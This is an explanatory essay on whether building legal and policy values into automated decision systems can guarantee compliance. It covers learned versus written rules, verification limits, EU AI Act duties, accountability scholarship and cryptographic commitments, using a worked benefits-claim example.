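# Whether building policy values into automated decision systems can guarantee compliance

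## What it means to build a policy into a decision system

An automated decision system is software together with the data, staff, procedures and organisation through which it makes or shapes decisions about people. The uses listed in *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) include approving loans, selecting taxpayers for audit, directing police to particular neighbourhoods, and granting or denying visas. Laws govern nearly all of these decisions, and many organisations add their own ethical commitments. Both kinds of requirement are policy values. Since the late 1990s, lawyers and engineers have proposed securing policy values in advance by designing them into the software, under names such as compliance by design. They disagree about how much this can secure.

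Suppose a statute entitles low-income parents to a monthly payment unless they have savings of more than €10,000. A mother applies online. Her bank reports €11,200, but €3,000 of that is money she keeps for her daughter. The agency's software rejects the claim within seconds. If the daughter's money does not count as the mother's "savings" under the statute, the refusal is unlawful, and a court can correct it if she appeals. It is much harder to know beforehand that no refusal will ever break the law. Somebody would have to know what the statute means for every household that might apply, and that the software follows that meaning. The bank records would also have to be right, and staff would have to handle the result correctly.

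### From statute to decision

A policy passes through four steps on its way to a decision. The first, interpretation, turns the policy into a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do. Somebody has to decide at this step whether "savings" includes a child's money. Implementation turns the specification into a program or a model. A programmer who types "10,000 or more" where the specification reads "more than 10,000" will exclude every parent with exactly €10,000. Deployment turns the program into a working system, with live bank feeds, old databases and screens for the staff. Even a flawless program refuses the wrong person if the agency's records merge two people of the same name. The last step is effect, in which the working system produces decisions about people. At this step, a caseworker may be allowed to overrule the software but have only ninety seconds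 to do it.

A strict guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input. To guarantee that every decision is lawful, all four steps have to hold. A program that perfectly implements a wrong reading of the statute will consistently produce unlawful refusals. Weaker assurances also depend on every step. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does can reach 8 per cent.

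### Written rules and learned models

Much depends on where the decision rule comes from. A written rule is one that a person set down and a programmer coded as such:

```
if savings > 10000: refuse the claim
otherwise: pay the claim
```

A learned model is a rule that a computer inferred from data:

```
score = 0.8 * address_changes + 0.5 * late_forms - 0.3 * years_at_bank
if score > 1.2: refuse the claim
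```

A computer, not an official, chose the 0.8. It adjusted the three weights until the scores matched, as closely as possible, old claims that caseworkers had accepted or refused. If those caseworkers regularly made some mistake, the weights probably reproduce it. Models in real use may have millions of weights or more, and a lawyer can learn very little from reading them. Kroll and colleagues point out that reading the source code is no more help, because the code of a learning program shows how the program learns but not the rule it learned. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives the same difficulty as a reason for regulating. When nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, it is hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly, for instance in an application for a public benefit.

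Designers have three main ways of embedding a policy, and they leave the work of interpretation in different hands.

The oldest method is to code the policy as written rules, clause by clause. People do all the interpreting before the first claim arrives, and anyone who can read the program can check what they decided. But they must settle every doubtful case in advance or leave it to a default that nobody thought about.

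Another way is to let a computer learn the model but put constraints on it. The designer can withhold a forbidden input such as race, although a permitted input may carry the same information, as a postcode often does (such an input is a proxy). Or the designer can write the policy into the mathematics of learning. For two groups A and B, the computer then looks for the weights that make the fewest errors on past cases, subject to a condition such as

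|P(refuse | A) − P(refuse | B)| ≤ 0.02,

which means that the refusal rates of the two groups may differ by at most two percentage points. The condition is exact, and a computer can check it exactly on the training data. Whether it still holds for next year's applicants is another matter, and so is whether "refusal rates within two points" is what the equality statute meant. A designer can also fence a learned model in with a written rule, for example that no refusal goes out to a parent with under €10,000 until a caseworker has looked at it. That rule is open to proof even if the model behind it is not.

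The newest way to build in a policy is to give it to a language model as ordinary text. The agency puts its guidance into the model's instructions, or trains the model on answers that people or other models have graded against the guidance. Nobody needs to write an exact specification. But the model then interprets the policy anew for each claim, and the designer has no fixed statement of the correct result against which to prove that the system complies. Testers can still measure how often the model's decisions agree with those of competent lawyers.

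### Proofs, bounds and test results

Computer scientists use "verification" to mean proving that a program's decisions meet its specification for every possible claim, including claims that no tester would have thought of. Learned models can be verified too. In the three-weight model above, more years at the same bank can never raise the score, because the weight on that input is negative. This reasoning is a proof that covers every possible claimant, but it does not prove anything that the savings statute requires.

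A probabilistic bound is weaker. It has the form

P(D(x) violates the specification) ≤ ε

for a claim x drawn at random from some stated population, usually with a stated level of confidence. Weaker again is a rate measured in tests: the agency tried n claims and k of them came out wrong.

Under some assumptions, the error rate in a test puts an upper bound on a program's true error rate. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of seeing no errors in n random claims would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that is about 5 per cent. So an agency that tests 3,000 random claims and finds no errors can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the program errs less than once in a thousand claims. This is a good result by most standards, but an agency that decides a million claims a year could still make close to a thousand wrong decisions. The calculation assumes that the tested claims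 resemble future ones. A recession that brings in thousands of newly self-employed applicants would break this assumption, a change statisticians call distribution shift. The calculation also assumes that whoever marked the 3,000 decisions as right or wrong understood the statute.

A proof that a program meets its specification covers all claimants, so it still holds when the claimants change. But the specification is somebody's reading of the statute, so the proof does not guarantee that the program complies with the statute itself.

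### Compliance and accountability

Compliance means that the decisions satisfy the law or policy. Accountability means that someone must answer for the decisions to a body that can examine them and impose consequences. Either can exist without the other. An agency may decide every claim lawfully but keep no records that would let an outsider confirm it. Another may wrongly refuse the mother with €11,200 and still be fully accountable, if its logs record which figure the program used and a tribunal can read the logs, order payment and make the agency change the rule.

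Early writing on law and software was mostly about control. Joel Reidenberg, an American law professor, argued in *Lex Informatica* (1998) that the technical design of networks imposes rules on users much as law does, so policymakers should help design them. Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) made the idea famous. Lessig counted code among the forces that regulate conduct, alongside law, social norms and markets. Regulation by code appeals to anyone who wants compliance, because a driver willing to risk a fine can break a speed limit, but not in a car that cannot exceed it. A car can measure speed, however, and much of what statutes require of a benefits office cannot be measured that way.

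Reidenberg also co-wrote *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al.), which moved the emphasis to accountability. The paper proposes designing systems to produce evidence, so that an agency can prove to an overseer that it decided every case under the same rules, announced beforehand, without disclosing everything about the rules or the cases. It calls this property procedural regularity and works through how to achieve it in the lottery the US State Department uses to allot diversity visas. The paper rejects the view, dominant among lawyers at the time, that transparency would solve the problem. Publishing the source code of an audit program may help tax cheats, and a taxpayer still can't tell whether the published rule or an official's whim selected her return. Designers have to plan for procedural regularity from the start, because the tools available while a system is being built are far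 more powerful than anything they can add later.

"Accountable Algorithms" calls for tools that work before a decision to guarantee that there will be enough evidence to review it afterward. The paper acknowledges that procedural regularity does not make the rules good policy. An agency that announced it would count children's money as their parents' savings, and then did so every time, would fully satisfy procedural regularity. The paper does argue that its techniques extend to some substantive requirements, such as blindness to race in credit decisions, and it discusses ways of reducing discrimination in learned models.

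Marino and Lane (2026) promise much more in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*. They start from the premise that "the future of all legal compliance is computational" and expect compliance to improve once human error is removed. They focus on AI developers who must comply with laws about AI, and argue that AI systems change too often and contain too many parts for human assessors to keep up. They also cite an estimate that the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act could equal 17 per cent of a system's cost. They propose two programs. An "Inspector" checks a system against the regulations and passes any defect to a "Mechanic", which repairs the system and sends it back for another check. This repeats until the Inspector finds no defects.

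Their design goals for the Inspector are more modest than the premise. They ask for high accuracy, precision and recall, which are all rates measured in tests, and they worry most that the Inspector will pass a system that breaks the law. They also say that the Inspector needs complete and current information about the system, some of it from suppliers nobody has reason to trust, and that checking this information remotely is still an open research problem. So even this proposal, among the most confident in the field, does not specify a strict guarantee.

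### What European law requires of designers

Two European statutes put duties on the design of these systems. Article 25 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires any controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to carry out the principles of data protection. This duty applies both when the controller plans the processing and while the processing runs, and the choice of measures takes account of the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. The article's second paragraph is worded more strictly, in that it doesn't mention cost and calls for measures "for ensuring" that the controller by default processes only the data each purpose needs, but these measures too need only be "appropriate". In *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, Bygrave (2017)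 calls Article 25 a "qualified duty" and expects its flaws to limit its influence on how engineers develop systems. The duty also concerns only personal data, so an agency could collect the minimum about each parent, keep it safe, and still misread the savings rule.

The AI Act of 2024 is more relevant to the benefit claim. Its list of high-risk uses, which the civil liberties group Statewatch reproduces in *Annex I*, includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Whether a program falls under the Act depends on how its decision rule was made. According to *Recital 12* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the definition of AI should exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Act therefore probably covers the three-weight model but not the two-line savings rule, so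 its design duties fall mainly on systems whose decision rules were not written by people.

Those duties centre on risk. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a risk management process throughout the life of a high-risk system. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and control those they cannot eliminate, until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Before the system goes on the market, they must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed beforehand. One sentence says that testing "shall ensure" compliance, but it means compliance with the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, which include acceptable residual risk. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* treats the Act as a scheme of proportional controls, stricter where the possible harm is graver.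 The Act calls for test rates and thresholds, but not for a proof that every decision will be lawful.

Under *Article 40* of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to harmonised standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standards cover them, once the Official Journal has published references to those standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden to public authorities, who must disprove conformity. The presumption protects the provider in a dispute, but it is not a guarantee of compliance. It does not make the system's next refusal lawful, and an authority with good evidence can still overturn it.

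According to the same European Commission document, harmonised standards "translate legal requirements into technical specifications". This is the step of interpretation, and the Commission has left the drafting to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, though it reviews the result. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make that work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

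The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. So far, only one standard gives a presumption of conformity. It covers quality management, which concerns how a provider organises its work, and has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

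Partly because of this delay, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as benefit decisions from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 9 therefore does not yet bind benefits agencies or suppliers. A system already in service by December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

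## Why accountability scholars speak of systems and not algorithms

The AI Act places its duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Newspapers and many scholars write about algorithms instead, and they do not all mean the same thing by the word. Kroll and colleagues address this confusion in their first footnote. Although their paper is titled "Accountable Algorithms", they write "computer system" where others have written "algorithm".

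In computer science, an algorithm is a well-defined series of steps from an input to an output. A longer note quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who required in 1968 that an algorithm always stop after finitely many steps, that every step be exact, and that a person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper. The two-line savings rule is an algorithm in this sense, and so is the arithmetic of a learned model once training has fixed its weights. Kroll and colleagues use "computer system" for the broader idea of software in use among people. They borrow the phrase from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) with Batya Friedman.

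Communications scholars often use the word more broadly. According to the same note, Christian Sandvig uses "algorithm" to mean "the overall process" by which someone uses a computer to do something, including people's decisions about what the computer should do and even how they present it to the public. Sandvig remarks that sorting algorithms "have their own public relations". Nicholas Diakopoulos starts from the narrow definition, a series of steps for solving a problem, but also writes that algorithms can make mistakes and operate with biases. Kroll and colleagues object that this makes no sense on the narrow definition, because a series of steps may be a poor choice for some purpose but cannot itself make a mistake.

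### A correct algorithm in an unlawful system

Suppose the statute counts a parent's savings on the day of the claim, and a father applies on a night when his bank's data feed is down. The agency's database does not accept an empty field, so years ago a contractor set it to use the last balance on file. That balance is €14,000, but the father has since paid for a new roof and has €3,000 left. The program compares €14,000 with the €10,000 limit and refuses the claim. The staff manual tells caseworkers to trust the bank figure unless the claimant sends a stamped statement within ten days. The agency's letter takes nine days to reach him, which leaves him one day to respond.

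The algorithm was correct at every step, but the refusal was unlawful. If the agency tells a court that experts have verified its algorithm, the statement is true in Knuth's sense of "algorithm" but false in Sandvig's, and a judge who doesn't know which sense the agency means may draw the wrong conclusion.

The narrow meaning of "algorithm" is more useful here because it lets an investigator say that the algorithm was correct but the system broke the law, and then look for the cause in the default, the manual and the post. Someone who calls the whole arrangement an algorithm can only say that the algorithm was unlawful, which suggests rewriting the code, even though no change to the comparison would have helped the father.

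Even an engineer who cares only about the program has to consider the environment it runs in. Kroll and colleagues point out that a program may behave differently depending on the time of day, the files on the machine or the other software running there. An observer therefore can't establish what happened from the code and its logs without also knowing that environment.

*Why AI is just automation*, a Brookings essay by Joshua Kroll, first author of "Accountable Algorithms", describes how the Stanford hospital system used a points formula to allocate scarce COVID-19 vaccine doses. The formula gave much more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of catching the virus, so senior staff came ahead of younger nurses and doctors on the wards. Only five of the hospital's 1,300 residents got a place in the first group. When people complained, a review added two more residents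 and kept hundreds of senior staff who were working from home. Nothing in the account suggests the computer added up the points wrongly. The essay calls "The computer decided" a fallacy, because people chose the formula and other people accepted it.

### How a guarantee fails outside the model

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) directs the same argument at researchers who build fairness into learned models. Most of them treat the model, its inputs and its outputs as the whole system. Selbst and colleagues, who count themselves among these researchers, call this an abstraction error. They argue that fairness is a property of a court or a workplace, and that the model is only a tool inside it. They describe five forms of the error, which they call traps.

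The framing trap, a failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair, matters most for guarantees. Many American courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A vendor may guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But judges often depart from the score, and if they depart more for some kinds of defendant than others, the guarantee may be worthless.

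Some invented figures for the benefits agency show how large the effect can be. Say the model recommends refusing 30 per cent of group A and 31 per cent of group B, comfortably inside a two-point limit. Caseworkers then overturn 40 per cent of the refusals in group A but only 10 per cent of those in group B. The final refusal rates are

A: 0.30 × 0.60 = 18.0 per cent  
B: 0.31 × 0.90 = 27.9 per cent

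and the gap is almost ten points, though the guarantee about the model is still true. Staff can also undo it without treating anyone differently, for instance by refusing everybody with a score above 1.0 instead of 1.2. Two groups with equal refusal rates at one cut-off may have very different rates at another.

Two fair models can combine into an unfair system. The online text *Science and Technology Studies* puts this as "Fair + Fair ≠ Fair". Suppose a parent must pass both a fraud model and an eligibility model to get paid, and each model passes half of group A and half of group B. If both models pass the same people in group A, half of that group gets paid. If each model rejects everyone in group B whom the other passes, nobody in that group gets paid.

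The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture the full meaning of a contested idea. A guideline from American regulators flags a hiring test when one group's selection rate falls below 80 per cent of another's, and computer scientists have turned it into a measure of discrimination. Selbst and colleagues explain that this comparison is only the first step in court. A program that checks the ratio does not cover the steps that follow. The employer may answer that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff may then show that the employer turned down an equally effective test that discriminates less.

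Two of the other traps concern how people use a tool. A tool that suits one court may not suit the next, because local concerns about fairness differ (the portability trap). A tool may also change the people around it (the ripple effect trap). For example, there are at least seven recognised reasons for punishing an offender, including deterrence and rehabilitation, but a score that measures only dangerousness may draw judges toward incapacitation, the only reason for which they have a number. The solutionism trap is to start with the technology without asking whether to build it.

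Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and older sociology, and they do not measure how often these failures happen. But they describe several realistic ways a system can fail, and any one of them is enough to rule out a guarantee.

### Who answers, and with what records

Accountability also needs somebody who can answer for a decision. The political scientist Mark Bovens treated accountability as a relationship between an actor who answers and a forum that judges, and Maranke Wieringa's 2020 literature review applied this to algorithms. According to *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), Wieringa distinguished the people who decide to use a system and set its specification, those who develop it, and those who use it to make decisions. In the father's case, these might be the official who commissioned the database, the contractor who set the default, and the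 caseworker. The list doesn't include the algorithm, which can't answer to a tribunal.

Nissenbaum approached accountability from moral philosophy in 1996. One of her concerns was the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a failure that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that her moral conception of accountability and Bovens's relational one belong together.

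*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) uses the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 as its example. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine crashed while converting a number to a format too small to hold it. The subroutine had no use after lift-off, and the backup was running the same computation. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The board of inquiry spread responsibility over several groups, from programmers and test engineers to project managers. Many of these groups could have exposed the fault, but each had attended to its own part of the project, and no individual had to answer for the loss. Drawing the boundary of a system widely helps investigators find causes, but it can leave nobody to blame. Kroll suggests that organisations can avoid this by making leaders explicitly responsible for the whole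 system.

Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to design the whole decision-making process so that outsiders can review it. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether the outcome was right. Courts check that the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, got the facts right, and avoided even the appearance of bias. The father would have a good case because the agency relied on an out-of-date figure, and a judge could see that without understanding a model. The scheme has four stages, each with its own records, and the right-hand column below applies it to his claim.

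| Stage | Steps | A record that would help the father |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The contract terms on missing bank data |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The contractor's reason for choosing the last balance as the default |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | A log entry showing that the feed failed and the program used an old figure |
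| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier complaints about old balances, and the agency's response |

Agencies often lack such records, sometimes because of secrecy and sometimes because of what Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity", where it doesn't occur to anyone that a choice, such as how to handle missing values, will matter later. They also insist that staff record what happens in practice, because it tends to differ from what the manual prescribes. But recording everything endangers the privacy of the people in the files and can overwhelm a reviewer. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever has to judge them.

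Cobbe and colleagues do not test their framework on a working system, and they concede that records do little unless some body has the power to act on them. Such records would not have stopped the father from being refused, though they might get the decision reversed and spare the next claimant. They also cannot settle what "savings" ought to mean. Lechterman argues in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that theories of accountability do not tell us which standards to hold people to, although formal mechanisms can still expose and discourage gross wrongdoing while people disagree about the standards.

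### Can anyone embed a value in a system?

Talk of building values into software assumes that software can hold them, but philosophers of technology disagree about whether it can. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) holds that a system can embody a value, and describes an AI system as consisting of technologies, people, social rules, artificial agents and the technical rules that govern those agents.

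Defenders of this view distinguish between the values designers intend, those a system embodies and those people realise by using it. A system embodies a value if its designers intended it to serve that value and, because of its design, it does so when used properly. For example, a sea dike embodies safety, but a badly designed pacemaker does not embody the patient's well-being, even if its makers intended it to.

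This helps sort failures. Everyone in the father's case followed the manual and the result was unlawful, so the system did not embody the law and the agency has to redesign it. If the manual had told the caseworker to telephone the bank and the caseworker hadn't done so, the design might have been sound, and the agency would have to look at training or workloads.

The account is a weak basis for guarantees. A system may serve a value well enough to embody it and still wrongly refuse one parent in fifty. The account also relies heavily on "proper use", which the agency itself defines. The agency could require caseworkers to check every figure, give them no time to do so, and count each wrongful refusal as misuse. The condition about designers' aims is also a problem, because if a system accidentally disadvantages women, defenders of the account will say that it fails to embody equality, but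 not that it embodies discrimination. A court does not have to consider that distinction where the law forbids unjustified disparate effects.

Other philosophers deny that anyone can embed values in code, or even in a sociotechnical system, which includes both code and people. They say values are what people consider important, while code is a string of symbols that have meaning only by agreement, as when programmers let 0 mean male. A sociotechnical system is at least partly social, so it can have a relationship to values, but people keep reinterpreting both the values and the system. The word "embedding" suggests that values are fixed things an engineer can insert, which encourages the belief that better code will solve the problem.

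One of their examples is Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. If the system embodied the protection of Israeli lives, what happened to that value when Hamas found tactics that let missiles through, given that nobody had removed it from the code? This objection is easy to answer. A system embodies a value if it tends to act in a certain way under certain circumstances, so Iron Dome may still embody the protection of Israeli lives even if it fails when those circumstances change.

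The argument about symbols would apply equally to statutes, and there it fails. The ink in a statute is not a value, yet lawyers say without confusion that the statute requires equal treatment. If convention can give ink that meaning, it can presumably give it to a line of code.

A better example for the critics is a gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs that fewer women than men saw on a social network. Advertisers compete hard to reach young women, so showing them the advertisement cost more, and the delivery software was designed to save money. The disparity came from the combination of this software and other companies' bids, so searching the code for a rule about women would not have explained it.

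The dispute matters less to the question of guarantees than it seems to, because both camps think good code is not enough. Van de Poel considers it unfortunate that so much of the debate has been about algorithms, and calls designing AI for human values necessary but insufficient. An AI system that adapts in use may stop serving the values its designers gave it. No one could have foreseen some of these changes, and others depend on choices people have not yet made. Van de Poel therefore wants operators to monitor such systems throughout their lives and keep earlier versions they can return to.

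### When the organisation only looks compliant

The father was refused partly because of a manual and a slow letter, both of which are the responsibility of the agency's management. Sociologists of law have long studied how organisations handle legal duties, and one of their findings complicates compliance by design. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on this finding and cites Lauren Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016).

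When a law tells an organisation what to achieve but not exactly how, the organisation responds with visible signs of compliance, such as a written policy or a compliance officer, while the work itself may go on much as before. Sociologists call this gap between the signs and the work loose coupling. Other organisations copy the signs to look legitimate. Eventually people take the signs for compliance itself, so the organisations that the law was meant to control end up deciding what it requires.

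Software gives organisations new signs of compliance to display. These could include a fairness certificate or the quality-management standard that now brings a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. An agency may have excellent quality procedures and still have a terrible default in its database. The standard is so new that this is a risk rather than a finding.

The workshop brought 78 people to Virginia in November 2024. Many held grants from a National Science Foundation programme on accountable software, and others came from government and industry. Albiston and colleagues report that "a lot of organizations" practise symbolic compliance, meaning their practices don't match their public statements or audit reports. Large companies build their own compliance tools, while smaller ones that cannot afford them ignore the requirements. Many developers don't know or are confused about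 what the law requires. These are the judgments of well-informed participants, which the organisers wrote up from discussion notes. Nobody counted organisations, so we can't learn much from the report about how common the problem is, though it is good evidence that the problem exists.

Participants also discussed what evidence a system should keep, and agreed with Cobbe and colleagues that logging everything won't work. They added that it is much easier to show that software did something required, such as displaying accurate information, than that it never did something forbidden, such as rejecting every applicant from a protected group. In some applications, nobody can fully automate the evidence that software obeyed a prohibition. There is also no "code court" to decide between two lawyers who disagree about whether a program implements a statute correctly.

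### The price of a wide boundary

A computer scientist might reply that defining the system this widely makes compliance impossible to test. The savings rule takes a number as its input, but an agency's inputs include flu outbreaks, budget cuts and caseworkers' moods, and nobody can write a specification for those. A wide boundary also makes failure easy to explain away, because whenever a supposedly compliant system breaks the law, its defenders can point to some part of the organisation they had not yet included.

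Selbst and colleagues admit that including every person and thing that touches a model would destroy the benefits of abstraction. But they recommend drawing a boundary that includes at least one technical and one social element, and stating clearly which parts the guarantee covers.

The right boundary for the system also depends on the question. In Kroll's example of a credit score, an engineer may ask whether the score reflects the borrower's risk of default, a regulator may ask whether loan officers use it as intended and whether applicants can game it, and a legislature may ask whether it worsens the position of groups that are already badly off. Answers to the wider questions often depend on measurements at the narrowest level. Kroll and colleagues also write that it is fruitless to verify an algorithm's properties if nobody can establish which algorithm produced a decision.

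A precise claim can survive inside a wide boundary if it comes with its assumptions. Suppose that a decision is lawful whenever the bank figure is current, the specification reads the statute correctly, the program follows the specification, and staff handle the result properly. The chances of failure then add up, as they did over the four steps from statute to decision:

P(unlawful decision) ≤ P(old figure) + P(misreading) + P(program error) + P(staff error).

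Proving that the program is correct rules out errors in the program but does not reduce the other sources of unlawful decisions. The agency can estimate how often figures are out of date by checking a sample of claims against bank statements, and it can audit files for staff mistakes. If those rates are 1.5 and 2 per cent, up to 3.5 per cent of decisions could be unlawful even with a flawless program, not counting those based on a misreading of the law. The rate of misreadings is the hardest to estimate because lawyers may disagree about which decisions to count.

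## What can be proved about a decision program

The chance of a program error is the only term in that sum that mathematics can reduce to zero. A program exactly describes its own behaviour, so people can prove statements about what it does. Reading the code and running it on test cases are more familiar checks, but both miss errors.

### Why reading and testing fall short

The Heartbleed flaw, which put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming mistake in open-source code. Anyone could read the code, but nobody noticed the mistake for two years. According to Kroll and colleagues, the best commercial tools for finding such mistakes also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from what the toolmakers had planned for. Deliberate faults can be even harder to see. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write simple code that secretly misbehaves, for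 instance by miscounting votes, but looks innocent to programmers who inspect it.

Testing shows what a program does, but only in the cases tested. Suppose a benefit form has ten questions with a hundred possible answers each. That makes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different claims, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three million years to test them all. An untested claim may differ from a tested one by a single cent and still get a different result. Some programs also behave differently when tested, such as the engine software Volkswagen designed to defeat official emissions tests.

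Reading a program's code and testing it work better together than separately. A tester who has read the savings rule knows that the program treats every amount up to €10,000 alike, so one test in that range covers the whole range. But a program with many interacting conditions has far too many such ranges to test. Logs don't solve this problem either, because a log is an ordinary file that someone with access can rewrite to show events that never happened.

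### Rice's theorem

No checker can examine every possible benefits program and always report correctly whether it would refuse a parent who has no savings. This limit follows from Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever.

Suppose a program H always solved this problem correctly. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to predict whether p stops when its input is its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that p will stop, and stops if H predicts that p will run forever. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program can always solve this problem correctly.

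The benefits checker fails for the same reason. Take any program P and any input x, and write this benefits program:

```
run P on x and ignore the result
refuse the claim
```

If P stops on x, the benefits program refuses everybody, including parents with no savings. If P runs forever, the benefits program never reaches its second line and refuses nobody. A checker that was always right about such programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

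H. G. Rice published the general result in 1953. If some programs have a particular behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The theorem rules out a universal checker, but a checker can still avoid mistakes if it sometimes returns "don't know". People can also prove that a particular program has a particular property without a universal method. For example, they can see that the two-line savings rule never refuses a parent with no savings. Designers can make proofs easier by choosing a programming language that excludes whole classes of mistakes. Several modern languages make the Heartbleed mistake impossible.

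Kroll and colleagues conclude that observers can never be certain a system has some property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. Designing for proof helps, but the theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It applies to methods that must work for every program, and people can still prove things about a particular old program written without proof in mind. Engineers have recently done this on a large scale.

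### A proof about a small benefit rule

An invariant is a fact about a program that holds whatever its input. A specification lists the invariants that a program ought to have.

Suppose the benefits agency has to add up a parent's savings from any number of bank accounts:

```
total = 0
for each account in the claim:
    if the account is in the parent's name:
        total = total + balance
if total > 10000: refuse the claim
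otherwise: pay the claim
```

The specification is that the program refuses a claim exactly when the accounts in the parent's name hold more than €10,000 altogether. Testers can't try every list of accounts, because a list can have any length. A short proof covers them all. It uses a smaller invariant about the loop:

after k accounts, total = the sum of the balances, among those k accounts, that are in the parent's name.

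Both sides are zero before the program has looked at any account. Suppose they are equal after k accounts. If the next account is in the parent's name, the program adds its balance, and both sides grow by the same amount. If the account is in somebody else's name, neither side changes. So the two sides are still equal after k + 1 accounts and, by repeating the argument, at the end of the list. The last two lines therefore compare the correct sum with €10,000.

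This proof assumes that the computer adds correctly, which isn't always true. Many programs store money as whole cents in 32 binary digits, and the largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647. A parent with €22 million would push the total past this limit. On most machines, the total would wrap round to about minus €21 million, and the program would pay the benefit. Trying to prove the program correct for 32-bit arithmetic would reveal the problem at the step where both sides are supposed to grow by the same amount.

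An assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition fails, takes less work than a proof. The assertion "total is at least 0" would prevent the payment to the multimillionaire, but only by crashing the program partway through the claim. A proof establishes before the program is used that the condition can never fail.

Engineers write long proofs with the help of a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. They may add logical annotations to existing code, or write a program and its proof together and then extract the working code. If the possible inputs are few enough, a computer can try them all. Engineers can also send a program with its proof, so that the recipient's computer can check the proof before running the program. Researchers have verified an entire operating system, and Airbus uses verification for its flight software.

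### Tying each decision to the announced rule

A proof about a program is useful only if the agency runs that program. American election authorities test and certify voting software, but in many cases polling places have used newer, uncertified versions to get a new function or a bug fix.

Procedural regularity is meant to exclude this. Kroll and colleagues require that a single rule be fixed in advance, that anyone with the rule and the inputs be able to reproduce the decision, and that no interested party control any random numbers it depends on. Their techniques establish all this even when the rule and the inputs have to stay secret.

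One of the techniques is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A simple version is

c = hash(r, m),

where m is the document, r is a long random number called the opening key, and the hash is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The agency publishes c and keeps m and r to itself. Nobody can feasibly work back from c to the document, and the agency can't feasibly find a different document and key that produce the same c. The random number matters because some documents are easy to guess. Without it, anyone could compute the hash of "refuse" and the hash of "pay" and see which one the agency had published.

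For the savings claim, the agency would make three commitments: A to the program, B to the mother's data, and C to the outcome. The agency publishes A long before it decides any claims, perhaps in an official gazette, and publishes B and C with the decision. If the mother sues, the court can order the agency to open all three and run the program again. If the agency can't or won't open a commitment, the court can see that it has misbehaved and may assume that the contents would hurt its case, as American courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

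But most claimants never sue, and until somebody opens the commitments, they might contain nonsense. A zero-knowledge proof solves this by letting people verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he has good reason to believe her, but he still doesn't know the colour of either ball.

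The agency's statement is more complicated. It proves that it knows a program P, data x and an outcome y such that

A contains P, B contains x, C contains y, and P(x) = y.

The public can check this proof without seeing the program, the data or the outcome. If A is the same for every decision, the public also knows that the agency used the same program each time. The agency can prove other facts the same way, for example that a credit score would not have changed if the applicant's gender had been reversed.

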